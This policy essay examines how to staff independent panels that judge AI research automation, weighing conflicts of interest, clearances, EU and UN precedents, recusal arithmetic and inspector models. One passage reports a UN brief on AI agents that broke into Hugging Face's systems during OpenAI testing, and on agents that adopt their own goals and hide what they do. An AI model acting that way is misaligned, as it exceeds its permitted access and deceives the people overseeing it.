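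Non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, could do more damage. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. That July Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the company had also used some non-disparagement agreements, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

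A finding that a company has crossed a dangerous threshold, or has misjudged whether it did, could easily count as disparagement. A panel should ask each candidate for a list of their non-disparagement agreements and get a written release from each company involved before the first meeting. Asking for releases would also show the panel which companies refuse to give them.

Whistleblower laws give former staff some protection, but mostly for reporting wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain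 employees who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act.

A company can automate its research without breaking any law or creating an immediate danger of that kind. California's protection also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it could leave out an ordinary researcher who works on model training. A former employee would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had told investors something false about its progress. None of these laws gives a general right to explain to an expert panel how a company's research works.

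Legal power to demand testimony would largely solve the problem of confidentiality agreements, since a private contract normally can't excuse a witness from a valid order to testify. A panel that depends on voluntary cooperation would need the companies to release witnesses from those agreements.

### Clearing fewer people, or clearing them sooner

The quickest remedy is an interim clearance, which an agency can grant while the full investigation continues. About 80% of vetted government workers already start on a preliminary decision based on partial checks. In the spring of 2026, these decisions took about 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. They let people start work but don't by themselves give access to secrets, and even an interim Secret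 clearance normally excludes nuclear weapons data. Interim clearances also favour people with simple histories, so a panel assembled this way would have fewer immigrants than one that could wait for full investigations.

An agency could avoid the wait by clearing a roster of experts before it has a case, but some good candidates would refuse. Cleared people have to report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, which is a burden for professors with collaborators abroad. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. People who publish assessments of AI for a living may reasonably decide that a few weeks on a panel isn't worth lifelong review. The agency would also need to check the roster regularly for new conflicts of interest, since a member could take a job with an AI developer after being cleared.

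The United States already has a standing group of cleared scientists called JASON, which was founded in 1960 and studies technical questions for the government, mostly over the summer. It had about 60 members in 2019, drawn from universities and private industry, according to the public radio station WAMC. JASON reported to the Pentagon on AI in January 2017, months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would need many new members to judge how a frontier developer does research now.

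JASON protected its independence in 2002 by refusing to let the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which oversaw it, choose its new members, Physics World reports. But it still depends on government money. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*), and NNSA gave it an eight-month contract. The next year the Pentagon requested no money for JASON, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

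A cleared group also has trouble publishing its work. In March 2026 JASON finished a study for Congress on how plutonium ages in nuclear weapons. NNSA had cited ageing as a reason for an expensive programme to make new weapon cores. It first released JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), an unclassified summary, with all the findings blanked out. The code on the blank pages refers to the legal exemption for internal government deliberations, not the one for classified information. NNSA released the summary's text in August but withheld the full report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. If an AI panel were modelled on JASON, an agency that disliked its verdict could similarly withhold its findings, and the developer could also redact them, as happened with METR's report.

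Clearing only a small subgroup would preserve more of the panel's breadth. If an estimated 23% of a nine-member panel were non-citizens, about seven members would be citizens, so the panel could probably find three to handle classified material while all nine judged the company's records. The other six would have to accept the subgroup's word on anything they couldn't read, and the subgroup might lean towards people with industry or defence ties. The panel could reduce that lean by choosing the three before checking who already holds a clearance. It could also ask intelligence agencies for an unclassified summary of any finding that might change the verdict, and record how each of the nine would vote without that finding.

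## What happened when official panels recruited AI experts?

The European Union and the United Nations have each recruited a panel of AI experts since 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to set up a third. The organisers had the same difficulty finding people who know the subject and have no ties to the companies, though none of these panels exists mainly to judge AI research automation. The EU excluded anyone who currently works for an AI company. The UN accepted company staff if they disclosed their interests. OpenAI and Microsoft don't appear to have published any rules.

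### The EU panel

The EU's AI Act regulates AI products and the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on those models, and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises it.

The panel's work comes fairly close to research automation. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, as an area of expertise applicants could claim. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about recursive self-improvement, incidents in which people lost control of models, and whether people can still monitor models.

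Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that hundreds of people had applied. He objected mainly to the nationality rules. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least four fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, if it has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover all the expertise it needs. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone who understands the most advanced AI.

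The Commission could have used that exception to leave some countries out, but it appointed at least one member from each of the 27 EU states. It could give at most 12 seats to people from the rest of the world, where most frontier developers are based, and it filled 11 of them.

### What the EU bars and what it publishes

The EU's independence test is much stricter about current ties than past ones. Members may not be employed by any AI provider, or have a contract with one, from the day they apply until the end of their two-year term. The ban covers every company that provides an AI system, so it excludes even someone who works for a small firm selling AI software to dentists.

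A literal reading of the ban on contracts could exclude people the Commission probably wants. The nondisclosure agreements that bind former staff are contracts, and even a paid ChatGPT account comes with one. But the regulation limits the ban to relationships that "could affect" a member's independence, so the Commission has discretion to accept people whose contracts don't threaten theirs.

Most other ties only have to be declared. The declaration covers jobs, consulting, advisory posts and research support from the past five years. For a September 2025 application, that goes back to September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT launched. The EU already uses a look-back period, which the AEF-1 checklist lacks. Applicants must also declare "non-monetary support" to their research organisation, which would presumably include the free tokens that METR receives.

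Applicants must declare shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's work, as well as the relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents. They must also say whether they have held a position in which they defended an opinion on the subject, which can reveal some convictions that purely financial forms miss.

A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission can decide that there is no conflict, reject the applicant, or appoint them and keep them out of particular meetings, drafts or votes. An engineer who left Anthropic last spring with $5 million of its shares could in principle get a seat. US law would bar the same person from working on a case about Anthropic unless they got a waiver.

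The Commission publishes the members' declarations on the panel's page but asks search engines not to list them, so someone who searches for a member's name may not find them.

### How many members have trained a frontier model?

The Commission publishes the members' biographies, but there appears to be no official figure for how many of them have helped train a frontier model. One way to find a minimum is to count the members who co-wrote papers in which frontier developers described how they trained their models.

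At least two members qualify. Jacob Hilton co-authored OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained to follow instructions. Kamilė Lukošiūtė co-authored Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method for training a model on a written list of principles. This count leaves out people whose work at a developer was never published, and people who had other roles at developers, such as Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI. Authorship also doesn't show what each person contributed to a paper.

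The true number is probably higher than two but likely still a small minority, since most members work in universities. Both papers also came out years before OpenAI's researchers began handing much of their work to agents.

More members know frontier models from testing them. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research. Zenner had argued that the panel needed outside evaluators like these, and members in their 20s and 30s rather than retirees. Zenner also thought ties to industry needn't be a problem if enough members had none.

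The ban on contracts applies to the member, not the member's employer. One of Apollo's staff could therefore sit on the panel while Apollo charged OpenAI for tests. A stricter rule would probably have excluded some of the members who know most about current models.

Some of the EU panel's 60 members have ties to one another, even though they were recruited from 27 countries. Five, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of the same research centre at the University of Cambridge. Ten belong to the research network ELLIS (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN's.

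### What an alert can do

The EU panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model, but it can't make a determination. To issue one, it needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the act's stricter rules. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, test the model and ask for changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it.

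If the panel found that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, it would also have to explain what danger this posed to the EU in order to meet the first test.

An alert needs the votes of at least 31 of the 60 members. Before the vote, one member, the rapporteur, can request evidence from inside the company with the support of at least 20 members, but the AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the material, so the other 57 members could vote without having read it.

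This arrangement protects trade secrets, and it makes staffing easier because each case needs only three people with deep knowledge of frontier research. It also gives those three a lot of influence. If one of them has a tie to the developer or a rival, the other members can't check that person's reading of the evidence. The Commission appoints the three in consultation with the chair and must consider conflicts of interest, so it can apply a stricter standard to them than to the panel as a whole.

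Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests. They may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for that. METR needed about six person-months to assess one company, and few professors could do that much work unpaid.

### The UN panel

The UN panel's 40 members write an annual report that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and they can publish shorter briefs on urgent topics. They cannot require companies to provide evidence, and nothing they write is binding.

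The UN's *FAQ* reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for 40 seats, or about 65 per seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The panel covers all of AI's effects on society, so the UN chose experts on children's rights, health and space radiation as well as computer scientists. The number of applicants is therefore weak evidence of how many people could judge AI research automation.

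The UN requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests but doesn't bar people who work for AI companies. The UN's *Panel Members* lists one person each from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, which also develops AI models. The EU's test would have excluded all five, an eighth of the panel. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, doubts that the panel can be free of undue influence when four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies.

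The first public dispute was over an expert's ties to a government. When the General Assembly voted on the list, Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The General Assembly still appointed everyone on the list.

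The UN accepted company staff on its panel, but doesn't seem to have gained much experience of training frontier models by doing so. None of the 40 biographies mentions such work. The closest is that of Leslie Teo, who leads the development of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia. Some members may have experience that their biographies leave out, since these are only a few sentences long, and the members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce all hold senior research posts. But the Google DeepMind member leads work on AI research and healthcare, the Microsoft member runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to global problems, and the Sberbank member specialises in governance. An appointing body that wants people who have planned large training runs has to look for them specifically.

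### Does disclosure to the UN count as disclosure?

On July 8, 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They pointed out that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' individual interests. The report listed the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations.

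They added that this was not evidence of capture, since members may well have disclosed everything to the UN, but that readers still had to take the UN's word for it. Other international bodies handle this differently. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

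Two other criticisms by Tucker and colleagues would apply equally to a panel on research automation. They found that the report relied heavily on developers' own evidence about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers often assess their own systems. A panel with no right to inspect a company can hardly avoid relying on such evidence. They also objected that the report presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", so readers couldn't tell who disagreed about what.

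Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish full declarations and to set up a conflict-of-interest committee that can require recusal. They also want pooled funding, so that no donor can be linked to a particular report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that had recommended creating the panel, as they declared at the end of the article.

The UN partly answers the worry about outside control by stating that its secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings. But governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the AI panel and left its leaders to write them, as Oweke explains. These leaders are up to five of the panel's experts, and the rules apply to them too. At the UN's climate panel, all the member states together decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

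### The Byline Times investigation

On September 21 the panel published its first short brief, about AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the agents. Four days later the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, identifies the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

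These ties run through donors, like those on Bak-Coleman's map of evaluators, and it is just as hard to say which way they would sway members. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was unfavorable to OpenAI. It concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Members who wanted to please OpenAI's investors would probably have written something milder.

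Donors who worry about AI might welcome an alarming report, though. Tucker and colleagues had already observed that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. They didn't doubt those members' integrity, and the members may be right about which risks matter most.

The UN could have avoided some of the damage by publishing the declarations when it appointed the members in February. According to the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres had told the members that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep their advice trusted. After that promise, even a minor tie looks worse when a newspaper finds it than when the member declares it.

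### The OpenAI and Microsoft panel

The third panel was to rule on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and had rights to its technology, but some of these rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft.

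Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to press reports in December 2024. Checking this would take accounting more than scientific expertise, though the test has little to do with what most people mean by AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

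OpenAI stood to gain if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would then lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and its exclusive right to host the programming interface through which other companies use them. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

The verdict on research rights therefore mattered less the later it came. A "yes" at the end of 2027 would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods three years early, and a "yes" at the end of 2029 only one year early. Microsoft gained from every year of delay, even if it expected the panel to agree with OpenAI eventually.

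The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so OpenAI decided when to ask it. If OpenAI had said nothing, perhaps to avoid alarming regulators, the experts couldn't have raised the question themselves.

The companies don't appear to have published any members' names or the criteria for choosing them. Staffing the panel would have been difficult. Current and former OpenAI staff often own its shares, and would have gained from a "yes" that freed the company from Microsoft. Many other people with recent experience of frontier research work for competitors, who might have wanted the partnership weakened.

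One strength of the arrangement was that Microsoft and OpenAI each had the money, the expertise and a strong reason to challenge any expert who seemed too close to the other. A panel on research automation would normally lack this safeguard. When a panel judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold, for example, nobody with comparable resources is sure to argue the other side.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. On April 27 they announced new terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, as did the technology news site The Verge.

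The panel formally existed for about six months and apparently never had a declaration to judge. One plausible reason for the change is that the companies preferred fixed dates and a cap to a few experts' opinion on a vague question. Regulators could similarly require some precautions to start on a certain date or at a certain level of computing power, though those triggers would not depend on whether AI was actually doing the research.

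### Independence against experience

The EU's and UN's rules lead to quite different results for the people most likely to understand AI research automation:

| Candidate | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher now at a frontier developer | Barred | Allowed if they disclose the job |
| Engineer who left last spring and still owns shares | Must declare both; the Commission decides | Allowed if they disclose both |
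| Professor with a personal consulting contract with a developer | Barred if it could affect independence | Allowed if they disclose it |
| Evaluator whose employer a developer pays | Not automatically barred | Allowed if they disclose it |

The EU filled all 60 seats despite its stricter rule, and its panel seems to include more people who have studied frontier models closely than the UN's does. This is probably mainly because the EU asked for that expertise, while the UN asked for a much wider range. The comparison doesn't prove that excluding company staff has no drawbacks, but it suggests that choosing which expertise to seek matters at least as much as choosing which ties to allow.

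Confidentiality also binds company staff, as it does former staff, so a public panel that recruited them would take on their conflict of interest but get only part of their knowledge.

Barring current jobs and publishing past ones, as the EU does, therefore looks like the better starting point for a panel on research automation, though it hasn't yet faced a hard test. EU and UN members give advice that others can ignore, so a wrong answer would do a developer little harm and is unlikely to move a member's shares much. Only the OpenAI and Microsoft panel's verdict would have immediately changed who owned what, and the companies dropped that panel before outsiders learned who would have served on it.

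## Which ways of staffing a panel could work?

The EU found 60 people for its panel, though few of them seem to have helped train a frontier model. A panel on AI research automation could be much smaller, perhaps nine people, but it would need more of that experience. Every rule about ties, clearances or availability reduces the number of candidates, and a simple calculation shows roughly how fast.

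### How quickly a pool shrinks

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2,000 people understand frontier research well enough to judge it, including those who work for the developers.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified to judge | | 2,000 |
| Work outside the developers | 20% | 400 |
| Hold no shares in a developer and had no recent pay from one | 50% | 200 |
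| Could get a security clearance | 50% | 100 |
| Would agree to serve | 20% | 20 |

If there were only twenty candidates for nine seats, the appointing body would have to take nearly half of them, so it could do little to select for knowledge or beliefs.

Willingness to serve looks like the most useful condition to work on. It is one of the two 20% conditions. Arithmetically, dropping either of these would multiply the final number by five, while dropping either 50% condition would only double it. But dropping the other 20% condition, which excludes the developers' current staff, would add nobody, because they all draw pay from a developer and would fail the next condition. Nobody can force experts to serve, but an appointing body can make serving more attractive. If better pay and shorter cases raised the share of willing experts from 20% to 40%, the pool would grow to 40, the same gain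 as from abolishing the clearance requirement.

The calculation also assumes that the conditions are unrelated, but they are related, mostly in ways that shrink the pool. Suppose 100 of the 400 outsiders recently worked for a developer, and 90 of those still hold shares or had recent pay. Of the remaining ten, five could get a clearance and one would serve, so the final 20 would include only one person with recent inside experience. The 200 people without industry ties may also include more academics who aren't citizens. If only 30% of the 200 could get a clearance, the appointing body would have 12 candidates for its nine seats. One link probably enlarges the pool, since people who don't mind the paperwork for a clearance may be more willing than most to serve.

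### Excluding people or excusing them

A blanket rule excludes everyone with a tie to any frontier developer. Company-by-company recusal lets those people join the panel but sit out cases involving developers they have ties to. Suppose there are three developers, and each expert has an independent one-in-four chance of a tie to each. Recusal would leave 75% of the experts eligible for any given case, while the blanket rule would leave only 42% eligible for the panel (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

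The price of recusal is that a panel may not have enough members when it needs them. Take a panel of twelve that needs seven members with no tie to the company it is judging:

| Each member's chance of a tie to the company | Chance of having seven members for one case | Chance of having seven for all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 39% | 6% |
| One in four | 95% | 85% |

The appointing body could recruit substitutes. Expanding the list from 12 people to 21 would raise the 39% to about 96%. Recusal would also make the outsiders with shares or recent pay eligible again, which would bring the pool in the illustration back up to 40. The list would still need more than half of that pool.

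These figures treat each member's ties as a separate roll of the dice. In a small field, members share employers and donors. Suppose six of the twelve work for the same evaluator, and there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator has a tie that disqualifies all six. When it does, at most six members remain and the panel can't sit. The chance of having seven falls from 95% to about 75%, even though no individual member is more likely to have a tie. (If the chance of a tie is one in two, the same clustering raises the odds slightly, to 49%, but only because the panel was already likely to fail.)

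Ties to rivals are an even bigger problem. If a finding about one developer would affect the other two, a strict body would recuse anyone with a tie to any of the three. Even at a rate of one in four, the panel would have seven members only about 20% of the time. So recusal works well only if the panel treats a tie to a competitor more leniently than a tie to the company it is judging, and under federal law that could require a waiver.

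### Eight designs

The next table applies the same invented numbers to eight ways of staffing a panel.

| Design | People who could vote | Where knowledge of large training runs would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Strict exclusion | 20 | About one member |
| Experts with ties speak but don't vote | 20, with 20 more to advise them | Former staff who hold shares |
| Members with opposing ties | Up to 200 | Staff of rival developers |
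| Authors with ties, reviewers without | 20 reviewers, with 20 authors | Former staff who hold shares |
| Generalist judges | Not limited by this pool | Witnesses |
| Career inspectors | Not limited by this pool | Training and daily presence in the company |
| Paid sabbaticals | 20, plus those who sell their shares and take leave | Recent staff |
| Foreign experts, with no clearance required | 40 | About two members |

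Strict exclusion is the easiest design to defend in public. The EU's ban on current ties is the best precedent, though it lets in former staff who still own shares. A panel chosen this way could struggle to interpret what it reads. If none of its members knew whether five successes out of forty was a good result, they would have to ask the company, and its answer could reflect the same bias that the rule was meant to exclude.

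A panel could let experts with ties speak but not vote, as cardiologists do when they write treatment guidelines. This has few drawbacks and keeps the experts' knowledge available. To stop the voters from deferring to one expert, the panel could ask two experts with different ties to answer the same questions separately and in writing. The voters would then at least know where the two disagreed, and could deliberate without either of them in the room.

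### Setting one interest against another

A panel could also accept that its members have ties and choose people whose ties conflict. Commercial arbitration often works roughly this way, with each side picking one arbitrator and those two choosing a third. Members drawn from rival developers would know what questions to ask, and each would have a reason to point out where the other was too generous.

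The main weakness is that rivals may want the same verdict, since a finding against one developer could bring restrictions on all of them. Rivals also can't safely read each other's secrets, which make up most of the useful evidence. If the two did disagree, the third member would decide the case alone. The panel would then need only one neutral expert instead of nine, but the choice of that person would matter much more.

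### Authors with ties and reviewers without them

The research organisation RAND has tried a more promising approach. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important ways to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Three of its twelve authors worked for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI systems for frontier developers, and two of those three had co-founded the company and owned part of it. The paper's recommendations include new protocols for auditing AI companies, which could bring Irregular more business. A fourth author had co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

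RAND kept these authors and disclosed their interests in unusual detail. It then had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in any organisation the recommendations could affect. RAND gave the reviewers the full disclosure before they began. It asked them whether any part of the method, including the interviews and scoring, could favour the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the recommendations were supported by the evidence and proportionate to it.

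Disclosure can backfire when the audience can't tell how much to discount the advice, as it did in the experiment with jars of coins. RAND's reviewers were in a better position because they were experts who knew where to look and were assigned to do so. The procedure also saves scarce expert time, since checking an analysis is quicker than writing one. But the disclosure statement doesn't name the reviewers or describe what they changed, so readers can't tell how well the procedure worked.

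The main risk is that the authors make the important choices before any reviewer is involved. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the RAND paper. On research automation, modest choices about the baseline could move METR's estimate for Anthropic from about 1.6 times the earlier pace to about 2.1, and a reviewer might find both estimates defensible. A panel could have its reviewers fix the baseline before the authors see the data. It could also require the authors to report the result under every baseline the reviewers consider reasonable.

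### Generalists who hear witnesses

Courts let people without technical training decide technical questions. A judge in a patent case may know little about chip design, but hears experts from both sides, reads their earlier work and watches lawyers challenge their evidence. A panel of judges, auditors and statisticians could judge AI research automation the same way, and finding nine of them without shares in a developer would be fairly easy.

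Generalists may even be better suited to part of the job. When the evidence is as borderline as METR's was on Anthropic, someone has to decide what follows from it, and whether the company or its critics should bear the burden of proof. Experience with training runs doesn't help much with those decisions.

Technical expertise does help when two confident witnesses disagree about why an algorithm improved, because a generalist may believe the more fluent one. That witness may well work for the company, since developers can afford good witnesses. A panel of generalists would need its own expert adviser and someone paid to argue against the developer. It would also need the power to make witnesses testify, because confidentiality agreements would otherwise silence many of the best ones. A full hearing of this kind could easily last longer than METR's 11 weeks, and the company's models would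 keep changing during it.

### Inspectors trained by the state

A government could also train its own judges. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from plant employees. Some recruits come from the US Navy's nuclear programme, some from the industry and some straight from college. All of them take the commission's training and must satisfy an examination board of at least three people.

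The commission tries to control social ties as well as financial ones. It discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with people at the plant. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own securities in companies on the NRC's list of nuclear companies. Most of the rules for AI evaluators cover friendships in much less detail.

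An AI panel might need only a few inspectors, but finding independent ones would be harder than it is for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, counted 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations in 2024. Two inspectors at each of five frontier AI developers would make only ten people. But the commission can recruit from the navy, which trains people to run reactors without making them employees of a power company. No government trains frontier AI models on that scale, so AI inspectors would have to learn from the developers or from a very expensive public project.

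Pay would be another obstacle. NRC's *Senior Resident Inspector Job* (2026), a vacancy notice, lists a salary of $118,192 to $150,430 a year. Inspectors may also get a 15% retention bonus, which would bring the maximum to about $173,000. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that compensation at Anthropic costs an average of $106,920 per employee per month, so the company spends $173,000 on an average employee in about seven weeks. The inspector's figure leaves out a federal pension and health insurance, but these don't come close to filling the gap. At OpenAI, stock-based pay alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

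Knowledge also goes out of date much faster in AI. The NRC gives its inspectors refresher training on their type of reactor every three years, but the way OpenAI's researchers work changed substantially in a single summer. An inspector could keep up with such changes by working inside the company every day, but not by taking the course alone.

The NRC's experience also shows that a shortage of staff can weaken independence rules. The commission used to move resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, so that they didn't grow too close to the people they inspected. In September 2025 it raised the limit to ten years because it had trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). One commissioner had explained in a *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2025) that the forced moves made it hard to recruit and keep inspectors. The Defense Nuclear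 Facilities Safety Board, a smaller agency, dropped its limit in 2022 because it had decided that keeping the posts filled mattered more than any concern about objectivity.

In its report on 2025, the NRC (2026) gave itself its worst rating, red, on both "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" and completing its basic programme of inspections. An AI inspectorate would have fewer people to choose from, so it would probably face the same pressure sooner.

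Governments can also decide to inspect less. In February 2026 the commission's staff proposed cutting basic inspections at a typical reactor by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The proposal followed a presidential order to overhaul the inspection rules. The commission adopted the cut in March but kept two resident inspectors at each plant. The plan may be sensible for reactors with decades of good records, but it shows that an inspectorate independent of industry still depends on politicians.

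Career inspectors seem better suited to gathering evidence than to giving the verdict. Ten inspectors with a legal right to be inside the companies could record how often staff had to step in to fix an agent's experiment, or which team had received more computing power. A panel could then base its verdict on that record without having to ask the company for it.

### Borrowing people from the developers

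Paid sabbaticals would bring in the people with the most current knowledge. A researcher would leave an AI developer for a year, sell any shares in AI companies, work full-time for the panel and then wait before joining a company the panel had judged. The US government already borrows university scientists for a year or more to help run research programmes, though few of them have to give up anything like the salary an AI developer pays.

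Full-time members could also defer the tax on the shares they sell, which part-time members can't do. The waiting period should come after members serve, so that their knowledge is still current when they start.

At Anthropic's average cost, a year of service and a paid year of waiting would come to about $2.6 million per person, or $23 million for nine people. Spread over two years, that is about a seventh of the yearly budget IFP wants for CAISI. A rich government could afford this, but ordinary federal pay scales wouldn't allow it, and Congress might be reluctant to approve it.

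Even full pay wouldn't make up for selling shares that later doubled in value. The people most willing to sell may be those who expect the least from their company's technology, which could bias the panel towards finding no acceleration. Panel members who hope to return to the same employer would have a reason to judge it leniently, though a long enough wait before they could return would weaken that reason. Former staff of private companies could sell their shares only when the company allowed it.

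Appointing foreign experts would cost less and widen the choice of members, but the panel would have to check their ties as carefully as those of Americans. The EU filled 11 seats on its panel with people from outside Europe, and an American panel could appoint researchers from Britain, Canada or France to study company records that need no clearance. They might still need export licences, and their own governments may have an interest in the verdict. Foreign experts can also have ties to the developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British institute's research director used to work there.

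### Who should pay the evaluators?

Most of these designs would still rely on evaluators like METR for much of the technical work, and those evaluators need funding. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

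That should be plenty of money, though finding the people would be much harder than paying them. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little over six person-months. Even if every assessor cost as much as an average Anthropic employee, the labour would cost less than $700,000, so a single contribution of $10 million could pay for about fifteen such assessments.

The best evidence for pooled funding comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes a two-year field experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative. They found that auditors under the existing system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

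According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the experiment covered 473 plants, and 233 of them got auditors chosen at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. In January 2015 Gujarat made random assignment and double-checking the general rule.

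The experiment is unusually good evidence that auditors give more honest answers when the company can't choose them. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pooled money alone mattered. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and an AI panel could copy them only in part. A second team could rerun a benchmark or recount the chips, but nobody can measure how fast research would have gone without AI.

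The cluster of readings just below the limit would also be harder to spot. Across hundreds of plants, such a pattern is good evidence that something is wrong, but with only three developers, a finding just short of the threshold could easily be correct. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, and perhaps only three or four organisations could do METR's work.

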